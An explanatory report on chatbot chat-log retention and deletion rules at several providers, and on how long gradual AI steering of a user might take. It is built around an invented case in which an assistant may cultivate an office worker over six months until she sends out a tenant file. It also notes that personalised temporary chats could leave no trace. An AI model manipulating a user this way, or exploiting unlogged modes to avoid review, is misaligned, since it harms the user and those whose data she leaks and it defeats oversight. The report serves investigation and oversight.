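# Chat log retention, user deletion and the evidence of slow AI influence

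## What chatbot providers record, and what a complete record would be

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally run on their providers' computers, so the providers receive the text of each conversation. They keep it for a time and then delete most of it, under rules that differ between companies and change often. Anyone who later wants to know how a chatbot affected a particular person must rely on whatever text remains.

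Ruth, an invented user, works in the office of a housing association. On 2 January she opens an account with an assistant and asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. She talks to it every day from then until 30 June, 180 days in all. In February she complains about her manager, and the assistant replies that he is being unfair. In March she asks it whether to skip a colleague's leaving party. By April she consults it about most decisions before she asks anyone else. In May it suggests that she keep copies of anything at work that worries her, which is advice a sensible friend might give. On 30 June she copies the association's file on its tenants and sends it to an outside address that had come up in the conversations. In January she would have refused to do this, and the idea would probably have offended her.

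Most of these conversations are saved in her account. A few were temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and she has deleted some others.

### Why the steps look harmless

Gradual steering is influence on a person's beliefs, attachments or actions through many small steps over weeks or months, whether or not anyone intends it. Ruth's six months may be a case of it, or she may have found something wrong at work and used a chatbot to think it over. Cultivation is gradual steering aimed at making a person willing to act for whoever is steering. If someone wanted the tenant file and used the assistant to bring Ruth round to sending it, that was cultivation, but the messages could be word for word the same if no one had done so.

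In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that a message may look harmless alone while the pattern across a long conversation, or several, looks worse. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported tests of models that the company had trained to use earlier warning signs when answering a later request. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. When the signs were in separate conversations, the gains on the default model of the time were 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on scenarios designed to be hard, and does not give the rates of safe responses before and after. In these tests, the danger comes from the user, whereas in Ruth's case the steps to watch are the assistant's, and none of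 them touches on violence.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to her situation. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, for the risk that a user would end up with false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. They argue that instances that look harmless on their own can still compound. The risk of distorted belief mostly escalated over the course of a conversation. The risk usually stayed flat where users handed over moral judgements or decisions, and for decisions the researchers suggest that people were returning for guidance on one choice after another. If such people change over months, much of the change must occur from one conversation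 to the next. The study could not examine this because privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts.

Harmful chatbot use can begin with an ordinary request. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. One of them began by asking for a story, a request no reviewer would have flagged, and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

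Computer security has the same difficulty, since some attacks only become visible across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026, when its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required business customers whose text had not previously been stored to accept limited retention if they wanted its most capable models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic withdrew the requirement within three months, after its business customers objected.

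### What exists when someone chats

The copy Ruth knows about is her history, the list of past conversations in her account. Each conversation is a series of alternating messages from her and the assistant. Along with the text, the provider may also store a time for each message and a label for the model that wrote each reply.

A user's chat history can omit text that the provider still stores, so an empty history is poor evidence that the provider holds nothing. An unsaved temporary chat never appears in the history, and the user cannot reopen it after leaving, but OpenAI may keep a copy for a limited period for safety purposes. Users can also stop Google's Gemini apps from saving their activity (Google, 2026). With saving off, Google still uses the chats to reply and to protect its users and the public, and human reviewers may take part in that.

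Providers also keep backup copies, which they can use to rebuild a system after a disaster. Text can stay in these copies for months after it is deleted from the main systems.

Stored memory carries facts from one conversation to the next. After six months, Ruth's might include her job, her sister's name and her low opinion of her manager. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature does not retain every detail of every conversation, and its newer version continually updates a summary of what seems relevant. Ruth's stored memory on 30 June may therefore be quite different from what it was on 28 February. Memory matters for gradual steering because it is one way an influence carries over from day to day and one place where someone might later look for signs of it. Some users also carry information between conversations by hand. A participant in the study by Moore and colleagues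 asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

Finally, automated systems rate conversations for safety. At OpenAI these include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and lists of blocked content, and when they flag something, trained staff read it together with the surrounding conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in July 2026, the company keeps the classification scores of flagged chats longer than the chats themselves, but a score contains none of the chat's words. OpenAI's "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, contain a little more. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's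 own evaluations. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a clerk's complaints about her manager would be unlikely to produce one.

Ruth can also create extra copies without thinking about it, by pressing the thumbs-up button under a reply. Anthropic keeps the data that goes with that feedback for longer, under a separate rule. Sharma and colleagues wanted to compare conversations over a whole year, but ordinary ones were kept for only a limited period, so they sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They note that people who rate their interactions may not resemble users in general.

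### Hidden from view and erased

When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from their chat list at once, but the provider erases it from its servers only later. This is true under both OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's consumer rules. Until then the text still exists, but neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat for the user. OpenAI also exempts some chats from scheduled erasure, namely those it had already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and those it must keep for security or legal reasons.

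Google describes the stages of deletion more fully in a policy that covers its services in general. It first aims to remove the data from view immediately, and may no longer use it for personalisation. It then deletes the data from its storage systems, often after a recovery period in case the user deleted something by accident, and sometimes in repeated passes to confirm that everything is gone. Encrypted backups can keep the data longer. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other organisations, follows a similar sequence. It marks the data for deletion, waits out any recovery period, and deletes the data from active systems and then from backups.

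Archiving hides a chat without deleting it. At OpenAI, an archived chat stays in the account for as long as any other saved chat. A user who reports that a conversation "is gone" may therefore have archived it, held it as a temporary chat, deleted it yesterday or deleted it a year ago, and what the provider still holds depends on which she did. Deletion by the provider also doesn't remove copies that other people have, such as a screenshot Ruth sent her sister in April.

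### The parts of a complete record

A complete record contains every message on both sides from first contact to the outcome, in order, dated, and linked to one person and to the model version that replied. For Ruth, this would be a fairly small amount of text. The median conversation in the logs of Moore and colleagues had 14 messages, so 180 conversations of that length would come to 2,520 messages, which one person could read in about a week. Heavy users leave far more. The 19 participants in that study had 391,562 messages in total, an average of more than 20,000 each.

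A complete record needs both sides of the conversation to show who led whom. Ruth's messages from June would read on their own as a series of her decisions, while the replies alone would read as a series of instructions from the chatbot. An investigator would also want to know which of them first mentioned the outside address. Moore and colleagues could study such patterns because they had whole exchanges. They found, for instance, that once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. The record should also include attachments, because a question like "what do you make of this?" is hard to interpret without the file it refers to. OpenAI can store a file separately from the conversation in which the user uploaded it, so one may outlast the other.

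To claim influence, an investigator has to know what came before what, and the order of the messages shows this. Dates also show how fast the person changed and let the investigator compare the conversations with other events in their life. If Ruth's manager reprimanded her on 10 February, it matters a lot whether the assistant first called him unfair on the 9th or the 11th.

A record must link Ruth's 180 conversations to her to show them as one history. Without that link, they are unremarkable chats scattered among millions. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which conversations belonged to the same user, so their figure of 0.076% is a rate per conversation and doesn't measure how many people are at risk. A provider may also keep text without its link to a person. According to Google's March 2025 wording for its Gemini apps (Google, 2025), conversations that human reviewers had read stayed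 in separate storage, unconnected to the user's account, even after the user deleted her activity. One of Ruth's messages could survive there and be of no use to anyone investigating her case.

The model version matters because providers replace their models over time, and two models may answer the same message differently. Someone who knows which version replied can investigate whether a change in tone began with Ruth or with an update and, if the old model is still available, send it the same messages again. The version is easily lost from the record, and Moore and colleagues could not estimate the model for nine of their 19 participants.

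The start of the record is needed to show how Ruth changed. The claim that she would once have refused to send the file is about January, and without the January conversations it depends on her memory or on the word of people who knew her. The end of the record is harder to capture, since the outcome may never appear in the chat. Sharma and colleagues point out that a user can act on an assistant's guidance and never come back to mention it, so they treat their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. For some participants in the other study, journalists had independently confirmed the real-life events.

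Even with a complete record of all 2,520 messages, a reader might be unable to explain why the model gave a particular reply in May, because the model may also have drawn on stored memory, standing instructions from the user or connected email. OpenAI lists some of these sources under a reply but warns that the list may not show every factor behind it.

Both studies worked from partial records. A partial record is any surviving subset of a complete record, such as a summary, a flag, a safety score or a copy held by someone else, like the sister's screenshot. Sharma and colleagues had a very large number of conversations but could not link each person's conversations over time, even though two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. Moore and colleagues had long chat histories from a few people, and report that such logs often leave out part of a user's dealings with chatbots.

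In Ruth's case, does a complete record of her six months still exist by the time anyone thinks to look for it? If only part of it survives, what can anyone learn from that part about how she came to send the file?

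## How long gradual steering takes

If the assistant had persuaded Ruth in one afternoon to send the tenant file, the whole record would be one conversation, and a provider that keeps text for a month would still have it a week later. When the persuasion takes six months, the January conversations are half a year old by the day she acts, and that provider would already have deleted them. The idea that an AI system would need months to win somebody over comes mostly from human spies and swindlers, some of whom have needed only days.

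### Recruiting a spy

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the six steps by which the agency's officers recruit agents, the people who secretly supply them with information. An officer spots someone who may have access to what the agency wants, then assesses whether they really have it and what might motivate them. The officer next develops a relationship with the person and recruits them. Training and handling follow, and eventually the officer hands the agent on to a colleague or ends the contact.

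Development is the step most like gradual steering. The officer goes from associate to friend, and then to a confidant who may seem to be the only person who understands the target. Small favours make the target feel obliged. An early request might be for an internal telephone directory, which is nearly worthless but isn't public. Someone who has handed one over finds it harder to refuse the next request, because people like to be consistent. American recruiters in the Second World War were instructed to let the target make the concrete suggestions at first, and to proceed by half-suggestions themselves. A transcript of such a conversation would seem to show the target leading. The advice Ruth got in May about keeping copies could pass for a half-suggestion.

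Burkett doesn't say how long the steps take, and one of his examples skips most of them. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000, intending to do it once. The cultivation came after this first betrayal. A KGB officer paid him and then persuaded him that the Soviets could protect him only if they knew who might betray him. Ames wrote out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

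Some dates come from prosecutions. According to the US Department of Justice, a Chinese intelligence officer who posed as a naval enthusiast recruited Jinchao Wei, a sailor on an American assault ship, through social media on 14 February 2022. The Coronado Times' *San Diego Navy Sailor Convicted of Espionage* reports that Wei began passing photos, videos and documents about Navy ships in the same month, so his first delivery came within two weeks of his recruitment.

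Kevin Mallory's recruitment took a little longer. The Virginia Gazette (2018) reports that he was a former CIA officer, three months behind on his mortgage, when a Chinese headhunter wrote to him on LinkedIn in February 2017. In March and April he travelled to Shanghai and met a man he quickly came to believe worked for Chinese intelligence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage*. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reports that he sold classified information for $25,000 during those trips, so the approach took at most 88 days. On 5 May he wrote to his contact, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid." In CBS News' *How a former CIA officer was caught betraying his country*, the US official John Demers describes such recruitment as "a patient process" that starts with innocuous information and moves on to slightly more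 sensitive material.

Mariam Thompson's case was much slower. She was a contract linguist for the American military with a top-secret clearance. According to the US Department of Justice, she began talking to a contact by video chat in 2017 and gradually developed a romantic interest. The contact claimed to have received a ring from the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linguist Jailed for Sharing US Defense Secrets* dates the request for secrets to January 2020, when the contact asked who had helped the Americans kill the Iranian commander Qasem Suleimani. Thompson then began opening dozens of files, between two and just over three years after they first spoke.

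The contact may have had little to ask for until Suleimani was dead, and we can't tell from the published dates when, or whether, friendship turned into cultivation, so those years can't be taken as the time it took to persuade her. Mallory, by contrast, needed little persuading because of his debts. How long steering takes depends on how far the person has to move, when the opportunity comes up, and how skilled whoever is steering is. Either way, a complete record would have to cover all those years.

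The authorities caught all three of these people, so we can't infer from their cases how long gradual steering typically takes. The cases do show that it can take two weeks or two years.

### Fraud and grooming

Criminals have industrialised romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message and then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking victims who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, and five people who had been defrauded. The researchers divide the fraud into a "hook", when workers send messages in bulk and pick promising targets, a "line", when they build trust, and a "sinker", when senior staff extract the money. The line takes "weeks or months" of frequent personal messages. That figure comes from the interviews,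 and the researchers did not time a set of cases.

Labour costs also affect how long the steering takes. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, and operators dropped targets who replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. The people who lose their savings are those the scammers judged they could win over in a reasonable time.

Research on the sexual abuse of children gives a wider range. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* puts grooming at "days, months, or even years", but doesn't show how common each length is. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* distinguishes grooming, in which an adult builds an intimate relationship with a child, from online solicitation, which may happen once and with hardly any contact, and notes that many solicitation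 episodes are brief. Pooling the two would therefore give a shorter average than counting grooming alone. Similarly, a study of AI influence that looked only for slow cases would find that the influence is slow.

### Weeks of conversation with an AI

The longest controlled experiments here lasted about a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

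People who talked to the warmer versions placed the AI about 14 percentage points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, a difference that had formed after a week and then held steady. Other changes appeared only with repeated conversations. After four weeks, the warmer versions had raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points and their wish for AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. After a single conversation, the differences were 0.9 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the comparison between those durations is weaker than the one between warm and cold versions.

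Over the month, how much people liked the AI also diverged from how much they wanted it. At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, their sadness when conversations ended rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, though most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. In all, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Anyone who searched Ruth's messages for growing enthusiasm might therefore not notice if she was becoming more attached.

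Part of the study compared people who discussed personal and emotional matters with people who discussed politics. The first group relied on the AI more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in willingness to disclose personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. Here the effect did build up, although most of the difference in reliance was already there after a week. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which suggests that influence can carry over from day to day in the user's own mind, even if the system stores no memory of them.

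Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, also ran a 28-day trial, with 981 people, in a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. These assignments had small effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

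People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may cause dependence, or people inclined to dependence may use the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the average changes in loneliness and social life. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, which a heavy user could match in an evening.

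Neither trial tried to get participants to do anything, but Gressel and colleagues did, over one week. They told 22 participants that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day each, but one of the two was an AI agent. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed for the AI against 18% for the human. The comparison is limited because those percentages represent about ten people and four, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university employees with six hours of training. Installing a harmless app is also much less serious than copying a file of tenants. Still, the AI agent was able to build trust and use it within a week.

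### A single conversation

A single conversation can also change what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and others across 18,978 conversations. In the last experiment, people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI, for a median of ten minutes, gave 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated. Those who had talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations averaging seven minutes had sizeable effects on political behaviour. This kind of influence isn't gradual steering, and all of it would happen within any retention period measured in days.

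Most of the persuasive effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's effect on their views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they found no effect on a new decision about donating. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) bases that claim on a follow-up of 47 people after 14 to 16 days. The short-term changes in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had disappeared by a later follow-up.

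This fading is the best reason to expect a patient persuader to return repeatedly. If the effect on political views had declined at a steady rate over the median gap of ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months. It probably fell faster at first. Even so, someone who talks to an assistant every day would have the next conversation long before the effect of the last one wore off, so the effects might add up. Conversations might also stop having an effect after the first few, and an experiment with one conversation per topic cannot show which would happen.

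*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help show how long gradual steering takes. It covers 770 Italian adults who each had four conversations, a week apart, about the same topic with the same model, and afterwards rated how far their opinion had changed. Other researchers can now check whether these changes accumulate from week to week. They will have to allow for dropout, because 2,644 people registered but the data set includes only those who finished all four sessions. People who found the conversations boring or annoying are probably missing.

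### Borrowing the human timescale

None of these studies documents a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) cultivating a human helper over months. The timescale of months in Ruth's story comes from cases in which a person did the cultivating.

The nearest example is in scam compounds, where AI already writes part of the conversation. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to draft replies to victims' messages. The criminals decided the purpose of the relationship. None of the interviewees described fully automating the trust-building stage, because, they said, trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Those interviews took place over a year ago, and a difference in cost is a poor reason to expect the practice to stay the same.

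Some people use chatbots for long enough that gradual steering could occur. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the average participant's logs would cover about 200 days of conversation at 100 messages a day, or about 40 days at 500.

An AI system may be able to work faster than a human recruiter. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the debaters they had coached disappeared. An assistant can also be available at two in the morning, when a case officer with other agents to run usually isn't.

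But speed seems to help with argument more than with attachment. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, moderately warm models produced the most attachment and the warmest produced less, so a system that tried harder might put people off. An AI system could also work more slowly than any scammer. Scammers abandon hesitant targets because their hours cost money, but a system that already talks to Ruth every day about spreadsheets has no such reason to give up on her. Time estimates borrowed from human cases could therefore be too long or too short.

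### A range of lengths

Any calculation of how much of the chat log survives should cover short cases as well as long ones. These six lengths cover the range found in the evidence, and each is counted from first contact to the act.

| Length | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Donations and political actions straight after one conversation with an AI |
| 14 days | The Wei case; also longer than the seven-day test with a harmless app |
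| 30 days | Changes in attachment and belief during the four-week trials |
| 90 days | The Mallory case, at its longest; "weeks or months" in romance-baiting |
| 180 days | Ruth's invented case, which romance-baiting makes plausible |
| 730 days | The Thompson case, at its shortest |

The evidence doesn't support assigning probabilities to these lengths. Experiments with AI cover only the first three, and they produced minor acts or none. The serious acts all come from human cases, one of which took two weeks. So 180 days is a reasonable length for a worked example, but a conclusion that depends on steering always taking months would be unsafe.

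The lengths also leave out the discovery delay, the time between the end of the steering and when someone acts to preserve the record. This delay can be longer than the steering. Prosecutors charged Wei in August 2023, about 18 months after he passed his first material.

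## What providers keep, and when each deletion period starts

At the largest consumer chatbot services, the 30-day deletion period for a saved chat starts when the user deletes it. If Ruth saves a chat in January and leaves it alone, it will normally still be there in July, and some companies will keep it for as long as she has the account. Many people mistakenly believe that these services delete every conversation after 30 days.

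A retention period is how long a provider keeps a text after a stated starting event. The period is a delete clock if it starts when the user deletes a saved conversation, and a write clock if it starts when someone writes a message. On a write clock, text disappears in the order Ruth wrote it, whether or not she does anything. On a delete clock, a conversation's age makes no difference, and the period never starts if she never deletes it.

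Four of Ruth's conversations show how the rules differ. The example assumes that she deleted the February chat about her manager on 20 April and the May chat about keeping copies on 25 June, and that she held temporary chats on 10 March and 20 June. It also assumes that each provider's latest rules applied throughout. She sent the file on 30 June, so the day after her act is 1 July.

### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, a saved chat stays in a personal account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI stated in October that the same limit applies when a user clears their whole history.

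On 1 July, OpenAI would have every saved chat that Ruth had not deleted, back to the first one on 2 January. OpenAI would have erased the February chat by 20 May. It has until 25 July, 30 days after Ruth deleted the May chat, to erase that one, so the May chat could still be on its servers or could already be gone.

The deletion period for a temporary chat starts when the chat is written. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, states that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days. It doesn't specify whether the count starts with each message or at the end of the chat, but this would matter only if a chat stayed open for days. OpenAI would have deleted its copy of Ruth's March chat by 9 April and could keep its copy of her June one until 20 July. A saved chat from January that she deleted on 25 June could therefore outlast a temporary chat from 20 June.

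Temporary chats used to have no connection to the user's profile. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI had added a choice between two modes. The default, unpersonalised mode doesn't use stored memory, custom instructions (standing instructions the user has written) or plugins. The personalised mode can use all three. The user has to choose before sending the first message and can't switch afterwards. Neither mode creates or updates memories while the chat remains temporary.

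In the personalised mode, a temporary chat can therefore draw on memory but can't add to it. If Ruth's chat of 20 June was personalised, the assistant could use what it had stored from nearly six months of chats about her job, her sister and her low opinion of her manager, but nothing she said that evening would go into memory. An investigator who opened her account on 1 July could read her memory and saved chats and find no sign of this conversation. OpenAI's own copy could be gone within three weeks. Personalised temporary chats therefore make gradual steering harder to trace, because one step can build on all the earlier ones and leave nothing in the account.

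Ruth could prevent this by saving the temporary chat before leaving it. It would then become a regular chat, and its deletion period would start when she deleted it instead of when she wrote it. If she had memory turned on, OpenAI could also use the chat for later memories.

Other companies may also hold copies, because some custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose) send data to outside services. OpenAI warns that these services may keep the data for longer than 30 days, even when it comes from a temporary chat. OpenAI may also have to keep chats for longer than 30 days for legal reasons, as when a court order suspended its deletions in 2025.

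### Anthropic

Anthropic's consumer rules now give the same dates for all four of Ruth's chats. According to Anthropic's *Can you delete data sent via Claude?*, as of May 2026, saved conversations stay in the user's history, and the company removes deleted ones from its back-end storage within 30 days.

Claude's temporary mode is called incognito. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, as it stood in November 2026, the company keeps these chats for 30 days by default. Claude doesn't use its stored memory in them, but it can still see personal preferences in the user's profile. An incognito chat can't be converted into a saved one, so a user who wants to keep the text has to copy it before closing the chat.

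Users can also choose whether Anthropic may train its models on their chats. If Ruth allows it, Anthropic may keep her de-identified data for up to five years in the systems that prepare training material. This applies only to chats she starts or resumes after turning the setting on. If she turned it on in May and then resumed a conversation from January, the five-year rule would cover that conversation too. Incognito chats are exempt.

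The five-year retention period is of little help to anyone investigating Ruth's case, because the de-identified text would no longer be linked to her. The company's ordinary record of her would be the same as if she had refused. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat the user has deleted, but it doesn't say when it deletes the de-identified copy.

Anthropic's rules once seemed much stricter for users who refused to let their chats be used for training. In October 2025, the company stated that it would keep these users' chats in its back-end storage for up to 30 days. Read literally, this means that the deletion period for every chat started when it was written, so only June's chats would have remained by the time Ruth acted. Anthropic had removed the sentence from its rules by July 2026, but it may be one source of the belief that all chats are deleted after a month.

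Before that, Anthropic's deletion period started when the text was written. In an undated version of its rules, probably from 2024, Anthropic promised to delete consumers' prompts and replies automatically from the back end within 90 days of receiving or generating them. On 1 July, that would leave only text from 2 April onwards. But the same rules provided for keeping prompts and replies "in the product" so that users could return to their conversations. These provisions are compatible if the history that users saw was stored separately from the back-end copy. In that case, Ruth's January conversations would still have been in her history in July, but if she had deleted one of them in June, there might have been no back-end copy left to recover.

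### Google

Even for saved chats, Google's deletion period starts when the chat is written. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as it stood in August 2026, Google automatically deletes saved activity after 18 months by default. Users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or never, and can delete chats by hand at any time.

With the default setting, everything Ruth had saved and not deleted would still exist on 1 July, because the oldest of it was only six months old. If she had chosen three months, perhaps for tidiness, Google would have removed everything from before April from her activity. An investigator would then have the months when she consulted the assistant about most decisions, but nothing from before she started doing so. This could happen without Ruth deleting any conversations herself, and she might have forgotten choosing the setting.

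The Gemini rules contain no 30-day limit for chats that the user deletes by hand. Google refers users to its general deletion policy, which covers recovery periods and backups. It makes an exception for chats that human reviewers have already read, and keeps those for up to three years.

Google also had the shortest deletion period of the three companies, counted from when a chat was written. In August 2026, it kept temporary chats for 72 hours and used the last 24 hours of a chat as context for its replies. The same 72-hour limit applied to all chats of anyone who had turned off the Keep Activity setting. If Ruth had turned it off in January, only her conversations since 28 June would have been left on 1 July.

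Google changed this in November 2026. Drudge Retort's *Opting Out of Gemini Tracking?* reproduces a news article that quotes the new wording. If a user turns off what is now called the History setting, Google will save future chats "for around two months", roughly 20 times as long as before. Google cited safety and security as its reasons. The quoted sentence is about the History setting, but the longer period probably covers temporary chats too, because Google's August rules treated them like chats with the setting off.

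Under the new rule, someone who looked on 1 July would find Ruth's conversations since about the beginning of May, including the suggestion about keeping copies, even if she had turned her history off. The February complaint and the April consultations would be gone. Both temporary chats would also have been gone by then under the old rule, but the new one would probably keep the 20 June chat until about 20 August.

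The same announcement allowed Gemini users to keep their chat history without letting Google train its models on it. Until then, as Drudge Retort notes, they had to accept training to keep a history, so anyone who objected had a reason to turn off the setting and lose the history. More users may now end up with complete histories. But the longer period applies to future chats, so anyone trying to work out what once existed needs the rule in force when the user wrote the messages.

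### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Replika

Meta has a temporary mode with no deletion period, because it doesn't save the conversations. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced this mode, Incognito Chat, for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026. Meta processes these conversations in a secure environment that it says it can't see into. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), closing the app or locking the phone ends the session. If Ruth had used Incognito Chat on the evening of 30 June, the only copy left the next morning would be one she had made herself, such as a screenshot.

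Outsiders can't yet fully confirm this. Meta relies on public logs to let others check its system. TechRepublic reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs in May and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 that had never started. This raises doubts about the checking, but it doesn't show that Meta could read the chats. Meta was still rolling out the mode in August, so not everyone could use it.

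In November 2026, Meta explained how users can delete all their ordinary Meta AI chats at once, after which the chats no longer appear in their history. It gave no period for erasing them from its servers. The chats Ruth had not deleted would presumably be in her history on 1 July, but nobody outside Meta could say whether the May chat still existed.

xAI's rules for its chatbot Grok closely resemble OpenAI's. xAI (2025) lets users keep saved conversations for as long as they wish. It removes deleted conversations, and those held in its temporary mode, Private Chat, within 30 days. There are exceptions for text it has separated from the account and for safety, security and legal needs. The results for Ruth's four chats are the same as at OpenAI if she used Grok's own app or website. People who use Grok inside the social network X come under X's rules. People who don't log in at all have no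 history to return to, though xAI may keep what they wrote on an anonymous basis, which would make it nearly impossible to tie to Ruth.

Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, had an 18-month limit similar to Google's. In May 2026, Microsoft described the history as the last 18 months of interactions, and in August it still gave 18 months as the default. Users could delete conversations sooner, but Microsoft's answers about conversation history give no deadline for erasing deleted conversations from its servers. On 1 July, all the saved chats Ruth had not deleted would still have been there.

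Since 18 August, however, Microsoft has been moving people to a new version of the app, and those answers don't apply to it. Microsoft's September guidance on activity history in the new app gives no retention period. Existing chats move with the user, but group chats become one-to-one conversations, and Microsoft warns that the other participants' prompts will not be accessible. This change could mislead an investigator. If Ruth and a colleague had shared a group chat in April, someone reading it in September would see what looked like a private conversation between Ruth and Copilot. Any of Copilot's replies to the colleague that remained would seem to be replies to Ruth.

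Replika is a companion app where the user talks to one artificial friend or partner. According to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations?*, as of April 2026, users can't delete their entire message history without deleting their account, but they can remove individual items from what the companion remembers about them. A user could therefore remove every memory of her manager while the messages about him remained, which is the reverse of a personalised temporary chat at OpenAI.

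If Ruth had used Replika and kept her account, the company would have her full history from January to 1 July, except for anything she had been able to delete individually. If she had deleted the account on 30 June, the company would permanently remove the history, but Replika's *How do I delete my account?* gives no deadline for doing so. Someone attached to a companion has a strong reason not to delete it, so companion apps may hold unusually full records of the relationships with the strongest attachment, at least until the user ends them.

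### The rules for personal accounts

The dates come from the providers' own rules, except for the date of Google's November change, which comes from the news article. "Not stated" means the provider gives no period in the rules described above.

| Provider and date | Saved chats | After the user deletes | Temporary mode | Automatic purge | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | None stated | De-identified copies; security and legal needs |
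| Anthropic, July 2026; incognito, November 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | 30 days | None stated | De-identified training copies, up to 5 years; flagged chats; feedback; legal needs |
| Google, August 2026; history setting, November 2026 | 18 months by default | Google's general policy applies | 72 hours in August; probably about two months since November | After 18 months; the user can choose 3, 36 or never | Reviewed chats, up to 3 years; security and legal needs |
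| Meta, November 2026; incognito, May 2026 | In the history until the user deletes them | Not stated | No copy, according to Meta | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, May 2025, still posted in June 2026 | As long as the user wishes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | None stated | De-identified copies; safety, security and legal needs |
| Microsoft, older Copilot app, August 2026 | 18 months by default | Not stated | Not stated | After 18 months | Not stated |
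| Microsoft, new Copilot app, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
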